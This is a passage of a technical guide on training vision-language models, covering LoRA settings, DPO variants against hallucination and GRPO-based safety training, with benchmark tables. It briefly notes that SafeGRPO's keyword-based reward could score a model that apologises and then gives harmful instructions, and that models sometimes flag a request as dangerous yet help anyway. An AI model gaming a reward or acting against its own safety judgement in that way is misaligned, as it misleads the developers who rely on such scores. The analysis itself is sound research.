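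For the 10,000-example mix suggested earlier, a reasonable first run would adapt every matrix in the language model at rank 8 or 16 and keep the encoder frozen. A learning rate between 1e-4 and 2e-4 matches Zong and colleagues' choice and fits the rule of using ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA sometimes performs worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and that raising the rank doesn't fix this, so a batch size of 32 is safer than 128. Each epoch would then take 313 steps, and a warm-up of about 30 steps would leave nearly all the training at the full learning rate.

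Testing is the best way to choose the number of epochs. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained InternVL2 for one to four epochs, toxic replies kept falling and MM-Vet scores hardly changed. Neither test measures over-refusal, which could have risen. Because an adapter is small, the developer can save a copy after each epoch and test each copy for harmful answers, over-refusal and general ability.

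If the model still hallucinates after this training, the developer can ask it directly about the details it got wrong. A model that can read a sign when asked but misreports it in a long description probably needs better training answers. If it can't read the sign even in a sharp close-up, the problem may be in the encoder. A second run on the same data, with an adapter added to the encoder, would test that.

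## Reducing hallucination with preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in the training set more likely, but it doesn't single out the mistakes the model would otherwise have made. Suppose a model tends to mention a microwave whenever it describes a kitchen, whether or not the image shows one. Training it on a correct description of a kitchen without a microwave makes that description more likely and every other answer slightly less likely. Because nothing in this training marks the microwave as the error, the model may well add one when it describes the next kitchen.

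A preference pair contains a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same question about the same image. Training makes the faithful answer more likely relative to the unfaithful one. If the two answers differ only in whether they mention a microwave, that difference is nearly all the model can learn from them.

Training a model to imitate corrected answers still reduces hallucination a good deal. In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,700 human-corrected answers before any preference training. On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to descriptions of 300 images, this step lowered the share of descriptions containing an invented object from 43.3% to 24.0%. Two rounds of preference training then lowered it to 8.7%.

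### The DPO loss

Early work on preferences trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with one loss, DPO, that developers compute directly from the pairs. For an image m, a question x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x, m) / π_ref(y_w | x, m)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x, m) / π_ref(y_l | x, m)] )

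- π_θ(y | x, m) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y | x, m) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
- The logarithm of their ratio measures how far training has moved an answer. It is 0 if nothing has changed and positive if the answer has become more likely.
- β sets how much a given movement counts. With a larger β, a smaller movement is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays closer to the reference.
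- σ is the logistic function. It turns the difference between the two terms, called the margin, into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that y_w is the better answer.

Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the log-ratios to +2 for the faithful answer and −3 for the unfaithful one. The faithful answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the unfaithful one is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ is 0.622 and the loss is 0.474.

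The size of the gradient from a pair is proportional to β × (1 − σ). This factor has fallen from 0.5β to 0.38β in this example, and it approaches zero as the margin grows. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model does not yet separate well.

With a low-rank adapter, the reference model usually needs no extra memory, because it is the same model with the adapter switched off. Training still has to run both answers in each pair through both models.

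### Where the pairs come from

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first preference datasets for reducing hallucination in VLMs. Human annotators corrected the hallucinated parts of a model's answers. The corrected answer became the preferred one and the original became the rejected one. Most of the wording in a pair is the same, and the paper's version of the loss gives extra weight to the parts that changed.

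*RLAIF-V* (2024) replaced the annotators with AI feedback. The model in training writes both answers, and another model judges which has fewer errors. This cut LLaVA-1.5's object hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 80.7% in relative terms, and its MMStar score rose slightly. However, a pair can't correct a hallucination that appears in both answers.

Nam and Jeong (2026) later retested RLAIF-V in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. They also found a small rise on MMStar, from 33.4% to 34.0%, but a fall from 61.9% to 42.4% on CV-Bench, another test of visual understanding. The training may have weakened that ability, but a change in answer format may instead explain such a large drop on one test alone.

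Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, combined expert correction with the model's own answers. Their method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about the training images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. It sees the image and a reference answer.
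3. The developer trains a low-rank adapter on the rewritten and reference answers with supervised fine-tuning.
4. DPO starts from this adapted model, which also serves as the reference. The rewritten and reference answers are preferred to the original ones.

The third step is there because DPO learns poorly from answers the model would hardly ever write. Suppose a rewritten answer has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, and early training raises it to −150. The log-ratio is then +50, which adds 5 to the margin when β is 0.1. If the other answer's log-probability hasn't changed, the gradient from this pair has shrunk to about 1/75 of its starting size, yet the model would still almost never write the rewritten answer. Fine-tuning first makes the answer likely enough for DPO to learn from it.

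Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO can never learn such answers, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes infinite. The penalty is infinite only when the reference model gives an answer zero probability. A language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is large but finite.

Experiments support the weaker claim that the model's own answers make better training data. Li and colleagues compared fixed human-corrected pairs with pairs that LLaVA generated afresh each round. Both runs started with a hallucination rate of 24.0% on Object HalBench. After two rounds, the human pairs lowered the rate to 17.3% and the model's own pairs lowered it to 8.6%. Part of this difference may come from refreshing the data.

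Nam and Jeong ran a more direct test by varying which model wrote the descriptions. For each pair, a judge chose the most and least faithful of several descriptions. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over five hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER, where lower is better.

| Writer of the descriptions | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
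| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.7 |

The stronger models presumably wrote better descriptions, but LLaVA learned much more from its own.

OPA-DPO used only 4,800 samples. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 13.0%, while RLAIF-V reduced it to 16.0% with 16,000 samples. In Nam and Jeong's tests of general ability, OPA-DPO lowered scores on MMStar from 33.4% to 32.8% and on CV-Bench from 61.9% to 59.5%, but raised them on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, from 23.3% to 28.0%.

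GPT-4V makes this method costly, and *IRIS* does without an outside judge. The model writes five answers to each question. The program then computes how much more likely each answer has become since the previous version of the model, once with the image (r_image) and once without it (r_text). The score is

S = r_image − 0.7 × max(0, r_text − r_image)

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The penalty applies when an answer has gained more without the image than with it, which suggests that the model is relying on language patterns.

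### When training ignores the image

A preference pair about an image can teach a model something unrelated to the image. If preferred answers tend to sound more careful, for example, the model can lower the loss by learning that tone. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed how serious this problem was in early work. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better.

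The remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. One trains the model to assign the same answer a higher probability with the original image than with a random crop that has lost most of the visual information. Because the answer is identical in both cases, the model can't satisfy this term by learning which wording is preferred.

The other term, called an anchor, discourages the model from making preferred answers less likely. DPO depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −3 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the preferred answer has become twenty times less likely in the first case. The anchor adds −log σ(β × log-ratio of the preferred answer) to the loss, which in this example is 0.85 when the log-ratio is −3 and 0.60 when it is +2.

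| Model | Training | Object HalBench (%) | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | AMBER answers with an invented object (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 43.0 | 2.11 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 44.3 | 2.28 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 27.0 | 2.96 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 54.7 | 2.19 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 49.0 | 2.14 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 35.7 | 2.39 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

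Plain DPO did little to reduce hallucination in either model, while mDPO clearly reduced it in both. The main results include no test of general ability, and their only measure of mDPO's downsides is coverage, the share of visible objects that the model mentions. Coverage fell by 8 points for Bunny and did not fall for LLaVA.

More recent work supports both additions. *IRIS* uses similar terms, and adding the image pairs lowered its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 19.3% to 8.7%. Li and colleagues found that general ability fell below that of the original model without the anchor.

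In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) used training examples that include a correct description of the image alongside the question. They measured how much the margin between the right and wrong answers grew when the model could see this description. After training with DPO or either of two variants, the growth was close to zero for most examples, so the models had learned to prefer the right answer without using the description.

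C²-DPO adds a term that rewards a larger margin with the description than without it. Another term applies the ordinary DPO loss to the example without the description, to keep the model from widening the gap simply by getting worse when the description is missing.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER answers with an invented object (%) | MM-Vet (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
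| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 58.2 |
| | DPO, no descriptions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 58.2 |
| | DPO with descriptions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| | C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | None | 16.1 | 35.5 | 49.9 | 78.2 |
| | DPO, no descriptions | 6.0 | 39.9 | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| | DPO with descriptions | 2.5 | 17.5 | 48.2 | 78.4 |
| | C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 | 49.1 | 78.4 |

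General scores held up well, including on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. But most of the drop in hallucination came from adding descriptions to the training examples, which an earlier method had already done. The new terms lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 2.5% to 1.6%. Ko and colleagues present this as a 36% reduction, but the difference is about three of the benchmark's usual 300 descriptions.

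The experiment is also weak evidence about whether models use the image, because it removes a text description. When the team removed the image instead, 18.2% of Qwen2-VL-2B's AMBER answers contained an invented object, slightly more than the 17.5% from DPO with descriptions alone.

### Easy pairs and the loss of general ability

Some pairs are much easier to separate than others. A rejected answer that mentions an elephant in a bathroom is obviously wrong, whereas one that puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate requires a close look. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that DPO quickly widens the margin on easy pairs and makes less progress on hard ones. They blame this imbalance for much of the damage DPO does to general ability.

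The method uses two existing models to estimate how easy each preference pair is. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the rejected one, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable the preferred answer is. The method combines the two results into a factor between 1 and 2, higher for easier pairs, and multiplies β by it.

Qiu and colleagues say this gives easy pairs less weight, but that is true only later in training. With their β of 0.2, an easy pair with a factor of 2 starts with twice the gradient of a harder pair with a factor of 1. Its gradient becomes the smaller of the two once the preferred answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by about 4.4.

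LLaVA models were trained on BPO, a set of 180,000 preference pairs. BPO's developers made the rejected answers by having a model answer with a degraded view of the image or having a language model insert errors into good answers. The table includes three tests of general ability. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions, with answers scored by GPT-4; GQA has short questions about everyday scenes; and SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

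| Model | Training | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER answers with an invented object (%) | LLaVA-Bench | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 54.7 | 36.4 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| | DPO | 43.3 | 35.7 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| | DA-DPO | 39.7 | 28.0 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | None | 56.3 | 33.9 | 71.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| | DPO | 39.0 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
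| | DA-DPO | 37.0 | 32.2 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 41.3 | 70.4 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| | DPO | 34.3 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 51.8 | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

Qiu and colleagues highlight the 7B model's score of 75.4 on LLaVA-Bench with DA-DPO, against 70.5 with standard DPO. The model scored only 63.8 before preference training, so this gain is not a recovery of lost ability. On GQA and SEED-Bench, standard DPO did lower the scores, and DA-DPO recovered part of the loss. Standard DPO also lowered the LLaVA-Bench score of LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, by seven points, of which DA-DPO recovered less than one.

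The comparison for the 7B model also changes two things at once, the weighting and the average β. Its standard DPO result comes from a released model with a β of 0.1, whereas DA-DPO's β, after multiplication, averages about 0.3. The paper includes standard DPO with a β of 0.3, which scored 56.8% on GQA and 54.7% on SEED-Bench. The higher β alone explains most of the recovery on GQA but none of it on SEED-Bench, where the weighting seems to have helped. Standard DPO's SEED-Bench scores varied between 48% and 58% across four values of β, with no clear trend, so repeated runs would be useful.

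The damage depends heavily on the data. With 10,000 pairs from the VLFeedback dataset, standard DPO lowered GQA only from 62.0% to 59.8% and SEED-Bench from 66.1% to 63.5%. DA-DPO scored 60.3% and 65.0% on the same benchmarks. VLFeedback's answers came from a range of VLMs and had no deliberately inserted errors. The 17-point loss on GQA is stronger evidence of a problem with that training run than with DPO in general.

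Deleting the easiest pairs did not work as well. Removing 10% to 50% of them raised GQA to 53–56% but lowered SEED-Bench to 50–52%. The hardest pairs are not always the most useful, because some have a "rejected" answer that is correct. A developer who gives hard pairs more influence should check a sample of them by hand.

### Fewer errors or fewer details

AMBER's coverage score can show whether a model has lowered its hallucination rate by describing less. The before and after figures in each row of the table come from the same paper, because published figures for one method can differ widely. For example, the coverage of HA-DPO, an early method, is 33.6% in one of these papers and 52.1% in another.

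| Model and training | Coverage (%) | Mentioned objects that are invented (%) | Answers with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V | 50.1 → 50.4 | 8.8 → 3.0 | 40.4 → 16.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPA-DPO | 50.1 → 47.9 | 8.8 → 2.2 | 40.4 → 11.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IRIS | 50.1 → 51.1 | 8.8 → 2.4 | 40.4 → 11.3 |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B, mDPO | 75.6 → 67.4 | 9.8 → 4.9 | 64.9 → 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPO | 61.0 → 57.1 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 48.6 → 41.4 |
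| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 74.8 → 64.1 | 8.4 → 7.0 | 70.4 → 51.8 |

LLaVA-1.5's descriptions initially include only half the objects, and this coverage hardly changes. The three models that start with fuller descriptions all lose coverage.

A rough calculation shows how much of each model's improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA-OneVision's share of answers with at least one invented object fell from 70.4% to 51.8%. If invented objects occur independently of one another, the average fell from about 1.2 to 0.7 per answer, or by about 40%. But the share of its mentioned objects that were invented fell by only 17%, so it must also have mentioned over a quarter fewer objects, which accounts for most of its improvement. The same calculation for OPA-DPO gives a 76% fall in invented objects and only about 5% fewer mentions, so nearly all of its improvement was in accuracy.

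Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* that RLHF-V used the model Muffin. Tables often present its coverage of 46.1% as if the method had been applied to LLaVA-1.5-13B, which would suggest a loss of about 4 points. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't show how the training affected coverage.

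They also report that INFUSE, which trains on 2,000 of RLHF-V's pairs without DPO, raised coverage. It first trains the model to keep an image's internal features similar when parts of the image are masked, and moves the features of the model's answers towards those of the corrected answers and away from those of the rejected ones. It then aligns image and text features while training on the correct answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of AMBER answers with an invented object fell from 26.5% to 13.0%, and coverage rose from 62.3% to 67.4%. Scores on two general tests rose slightly.

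This result would show that a model can become more accurate without giving less detailed answers, but it needs confirmation. The paper reports an overall MMHal-Bench score of 3.78 for LLaVA-1.5 with INFUSE, although the model's scores on the eight equally sized question types average only 3.10.

Coverage also counts only objects. In one example from the paper, the original Qwen3-VL describes a child's shirt as striped in orange, red and white. After training, the model mentions the stripes but not their colours. Both descriptions get the same credit for the shirt. A developer who cares about such details has to measure them separately, for instance by having people count the correct statements in a sample of descriptions.

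Caution can also affect yes/no questions. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, say that their method made models answer "Yes" less often, which lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy appears to fall from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with their method. But the original model is the only one in the table whose accuracy (90.0) is higher than its F1 (86.0). If those two figures were swapped by mistake, accuracy started at 86.0% and hardly changed. The share of "Yes" answers before and after training would be clearer evidence of caution.

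### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

Most of these methods are known for their results on LLaVA-v1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates often and has had no preference training. Nam and Jeong ran the broadest test of whether newer models benefit as much. In their method, ViPSy, the model captions an image several times, and an image generator makes a picture from each caption. A judge model lists the objects that the original and the new pictures have in common. The model then writes eight more descriptions using this list as a guide, and the judge selects the best and worst for DPO.

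The hallucination score is the same five-part average as before, and the general score averages MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench.

| Model | Hallucination score | Relative fall (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 → 3.7 | 85 | 39.5 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 → 8.2 | 14 | 64.9 → 66.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.7 → 5.8 | 12 | 48.9 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 → 6.8 | 22 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
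| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.5 → 8.7 | 24 | 58.0 → 59.5 |

Hallucination also falls in the newer models, but by less than in LLaVA. The newer models started with far fewer errors, so they had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain the difference because LLaVA ended up with a lower hallucination score than any of them. LLaVA may simply mention fewer objects, but ViPSy doesn't report coverage, so its results can't show whether it does.

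Other results on newer models are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5,700 of RLHF-V's pairs. Plain DPO reduced the share of AMBER answers with an invented object from 44.4% to 22.6%. Their variant, which gives more weight to words the model fails to connect with the image, reduced it to 14.7%. INFUSE halved Qwen3-VL-8B's rate. But plain DPO lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's rate on Object HalBench and raised it on AMBER.

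These results suggest that hallucination in a current model would fall by between 10% and 50%, rather than by the 70% or more seen in LLaVA. It is often unclear how much of the reduction comes from shorter descriptions. The newer models in these experiments are all small, so the results provide little evidence about the largest ones.

### Settings for a first run

The simplest reasonable recipe, following OPA-DPO, is to collect the model's own answers, correct them with few changes, fine-tune the model briefly on the corrections, and then run DPO with an anchor and image pairs. A few thousand pairs should be enough. In *IRIS*, 1,000 pairs did not improve results on Object HalBench after two rounds, whereas 3,000 lowered the hallucination rate from 24.0% to 11.0% and 5,700 lowered it to 8.6%.

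Preference training needs a much lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. The DPO runs with LoRA described here used between 2e-6 and 1e-5, compared with the 1e-4 to 2e-4 suggested earlier for supervised training. They used a β of 0.1 or 0.2, ranks from 32 to 128 and one to three epochs.

The developer should compare hallucination rates, coverage, answer length and the share of "Yes" answers across the copies saved after each epoch. If coverage falls along with errors, an earlier copy or a higher β may be better. The developer should also repeat the harm tests, because training against hallucination can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

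## Training models that reason before they answer

Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, for example, can first describe the picture and work through the question. This creates two new problems for training. The reasoning may contain an invented object or dangerous instructions even when the answer looks fine. The answer also may not follow from the reasoning, as when a model notes that a request is dangerous and then helps with it anyway.

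Models trained to reason before they answer can pay less attention to the image. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning models R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka with their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers directly. Both reasoning models hallucinated more on AMBER. On 300 COCO photographs, they also gave less attention to the image and more to text. One likely reason is that reasoning produces more text, as other long answers do.

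### Group relative policy optimization

SFT and DPO both need written answers for the model to copy or compare. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, needs only prompts and a way to score whatever the model writes. For each prompt, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A program or judge model gives each answer a reward, r_i.
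3. The program computes the group's average reward, r̄, and standard deviation, s, and from them each answer's advantage: A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + δ). The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer had received a 1, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

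If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens whether the answers are all good or all harmful, so GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

Many versions also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from a reference model's. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the reference model in DPO.

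### How SafeGRPO scores the reasoning and the answer

A program can't check whether a reply is safe as easily as it can check a mathematical answer against the known result. SafeGRPO (Rong et al., November 2025) addresses this by making the model state its safety judgements in a fixed format that a program can read.

The training set, SafeTag-VL-3K, has about 3,000 image-text pairs. Most come from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and 300 are text samples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, which the team put into images. GPT-5 rated the safety of the image, the text and their combination from 0 to 10, and gave its confidence in each rating. The team labelled ratings of 0 to 3 as unsafe and 7 to 10 as safe. They discarded pairs with a rating in between or a confidence below 7.

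The training prompt has the model describe the image, judge the image, then the text, then the two together, and finally summarise the risks. After each judgement, the model writes a "safe" or "unsafe" tag. If it tags the combination as unsafe, it should refuse and briefly explain why. Otherwise it should answer normally.

The reward for an output is

R = F × (0.5 × R_tag + 0.5 × R_behaviour)

- F is 1 if the output has all the tags in the right order followed by an answer, and 0 otherwise.
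- R_tag is 0 if the tag for the combination is wrong. If that tag is right, R_tag is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image tag and 0.25 for a correct text tag.
- R_behaviour is 1 if the combination tag is right and the model also refuses or answers as it should. Otherwise it is 0.

| Output, in the correct format | R_tag | R_behaviour | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the text tag wrong | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
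| All tags correct, but the model helps with an unsafe request | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Combination tag wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that tags a dangerous request as safe but then refuses it receives no reward, even though refusing was right. The reward therefore favours answers that follow from the reasoning.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which makes their sizes matter less. If seven of eight outputs earn 1, the other output's advantage is about −2.65 whether it only got its text tag wrong or helped with a dangerous request. Late in training, when most outputs are perfect, a mislabelled question can therefore count as heavily as a harmful answer.

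### SafeGRPO's results and limits

Rong and colleagues trained two models with eight sampled outputs per prompt, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a KL weight of 0.01. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Higher is better in every row except MOSSBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 84.4 | 99.6 |
| VLGuard test set | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 90.9 | 99.4 |
| Average of these three jailbreak tests | 89.3 | 99.0 |
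| SIUO | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| MOSSBench, harmless requests refused (%) | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Average of five general tests | 78.0 | 78.8 |

The 4B model followed the same pattern. Its jailbreak average rose from 90.6 to 99.2, its MOSSBench refusals fell from 27.0% to 24.3%, and its general average rose from 76.3 to 78.1. The MOSSBench percentages are consistent with a 300-question test, so the 8B model's one-point fall amounts to three answers. That suggests over-refusal did not rise much, but it is weak evidence that over-refusal fell. The paper's supervised baselines did far worse on over-refusal and general ability.

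SIUO is probably the most informative of the safety tests. It requires models to judge the picture and text together, as SafeGRPO trains them to do, and SIUO's pictures, unlike VLGuard's, don't come from the collections used in training.

Rong and colleagues do not report a comparison with the untrained model given the same five-step prompt. This baseline would be useful because a safety instruction alone greatly raised LLaVA's score on VLSBench. They did find that using only the tag reward or only the behaviour reward gave lower safety scores than using both.

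The reward can misjudge answers because the program detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". A model that apologises and then gives harmful instructions would earn full marks for behaviour. A helpful answer about cleaning products would lose those marks for explaining that a mixture is unsafe, and a good reason-only refusal would lose them if it avoided the listed words. The reward also doesn't check whether an answer to a safe question is correct. General scores still held up, perhaps because the low learning rate and KL penalty kept the model close to the original.

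Judge models supplied both the labels and the test scores. Volunteers checked a sample of GPT-5's labels and largely agreed with them, but the paper doesn't report an agreement rate. GPT-4o-mini scored the safety tests. Like GPT-5, it is an OpenAI model, so the labels and scores may both reflect OpenAI's standard of what counts as safe. Discarding uncertain pairs probably made the labels more accurate, but it also removed the borderline requests, where developers most need to know whether a model refuses too often.

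### SaFeR-VLM and learning from unsafe answers

*SaFeR-VLM*, by Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), also uses GRPO, but scores the outputs with a 7B reward model instead of fixed rules. The reward model gives the reasoning and the answer separate scores from 1 to 10, based on criteria such as logic, factual accuracy, use of the image and safety awareness. If it finds a hallucination, neither score can exceed 4. A reward model can cover answer quality, which SafeGRPO's rules don't measure, but it is harder to inspect and needs extra computing. Yi and colleagues used two of their eight GPUs just to run theirs.

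The team chose its training data to suit GRPO. Seven VLMs each answered about 159,000 prompts three times, and the team kept 10,000 prompts on which the answers were of middling quality and varied a lot. These prompts are more likely to produce different rewards within a group of answers, so fewer are wasted.

When the reward model judges an answer unsafe, the model being trained explains what was wrong with it and then writes a corrected answer, which the reward model scores. This gives the model something to learn from even if all its first attempts were harmful. According to the paper's formula, however, training directly changes only the probability of the explanation and the correction, not that of the unsafe first attempt.

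Yi and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning and the answer separately, and each counted as safe only if it received the top safety score. The figures are averages over six safety benchmarks.

| Training | Safe (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Reward for the answer only | 58.6 | 71.2 |
| Reward for the reasoning only | 57.7 | 71.4 |
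| Both rewards | 63.8 | 75.2 |
| Both rewards, with correction of unsafe answers | 70.2 | 79.0 |

Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer raised safety by about 5 points, and adding corrections raised it by another 6. The full method raised the 7B model's safety from 49.3% to 81.9% and its helpfulness from 73.3% to 84.5%.

These figures don't show whether SaFeR-VLM works better than SafeGRPO, because SaFeR-VLM started from older, less safe models and used a stricter scale. SafeGRPO has better evidence about side effects, because its tests included over-refusal and general ability. The main results for SaFeR-VLM measure helpfulness only on safety benchmarks.

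### Hallucination in the reasoning

Preference training can improve a reasoning model's answers while leaving many errors in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied OPA-DPO, the correction-based method from the previous section, to a reasoning model. They then repeated the training with pairs that differed only in the final answer. The two models had similar hallucination rates, so the first seems to have learned little from the differences in reasoning. After OPA-DPO, invented objects still appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answers. Length may explain part of this gap, because a longer text has more chances to include an error.

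Kong and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both found that when the reasoning contained no invented objects, the answer almost always contained none either. When the reasoning did contain one, the answer often did too. Both teams conclude that errors spread from the reasoning to the answer. That is plausible, but a clear photograph of a few common objects would tend to produce clean reasoning and a clean answer even if errors did not spread. A better test would be to insert a false object into otherwise correct reasoning and check whether it appears in the answer. The two papers also share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

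Kong and colleagues' method, RC-DPO, adds a term to the DPO loss. It uses one good answer, a_w, with two versions of the reasoning, a good one, c_w, and a damaged one, c_l:

L_RC = −log σ( β log [π_θ(a_w | x, m, c_w) / π_ref(a_w | x, m, c_w)] − β log [π_θ(a_w | x, m, c_l) / π_ref(a_w | x, m, c_l)] )

The total loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus 0.1 × L_RC. L_RC trains the model to assign the answer a higher probability after good reasoning than after damaged reasoning. It resembles the term in mDPO that compares the same answer given an intact image and given a cropped one.

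To get good reasoning, the team had the model explore many possible sequences of steps while a verifier scored them for accuracy and logic. To get damaged reasoning, they deleted the 20% of tokens in an ordinary output that attended most to the image. This produces broken text rather than a believable mistake, so the model might partly learn to rely less on text with missing words. The term also acts only on the answer's probability, so it trains the answer to depend on the reasoning but leaves ordinary DPO to make the reasoning more accurate.

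Fang and colleagues' method, C3PO, trains on the reasoning directly. It first removes the least informative 10% of tokens from the model's own reasoning and fine-tunes the model on the shortened version. Qwen3-VL then corrects errors in the model's reasoning, and DPO teaches the model to prefer the corrected version. The rejected versions include the original and two that the team provoked, one by hiding parts of the image and the other by telling the model to rely on its expectations. One DPO term covers the reasoning alone, and another covers the reasoning and answer together.

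Three models appear in both papers. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with an invented object, for 300 COCO images.

| Model | New method | Original | After OPA-DPO | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | RC-DPO | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| | C3PO | 36.7 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| MM-Eureka | RC-DPO | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| | C3PO | 44.0 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RC-DPO | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
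| | C3PO | 41.7 | 40.0 | 38.0 |

RC-DPO's gains are much larger than C3PO's. On R1-Onevision, C3PO's improvement is only five descriptions out of 300. But the original MM-Eureka and ThinkLite-VL scored about 10 points worse in the C3PO paper than in the RC-DPO paper, so the two teams must have measured hallucination differently. The methods therefore can't be ranked precisely.

C3PO's largest gain was on another model, Orsta-R1, whose rate fell from 40.7% to 35.3%. The rate was 37.3% without the reasoning-only term and 39.7% without the term for reasoning and answer together. Training on the reasoning alone therefore seems to help, but less than training on the complete output. C3PO also raised Orsta-R1's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 82.9% to 84.6%. Fang and colleagues report that the model's descriptions became longer, so C3PO probably did not reduce errors just by making it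 write less.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

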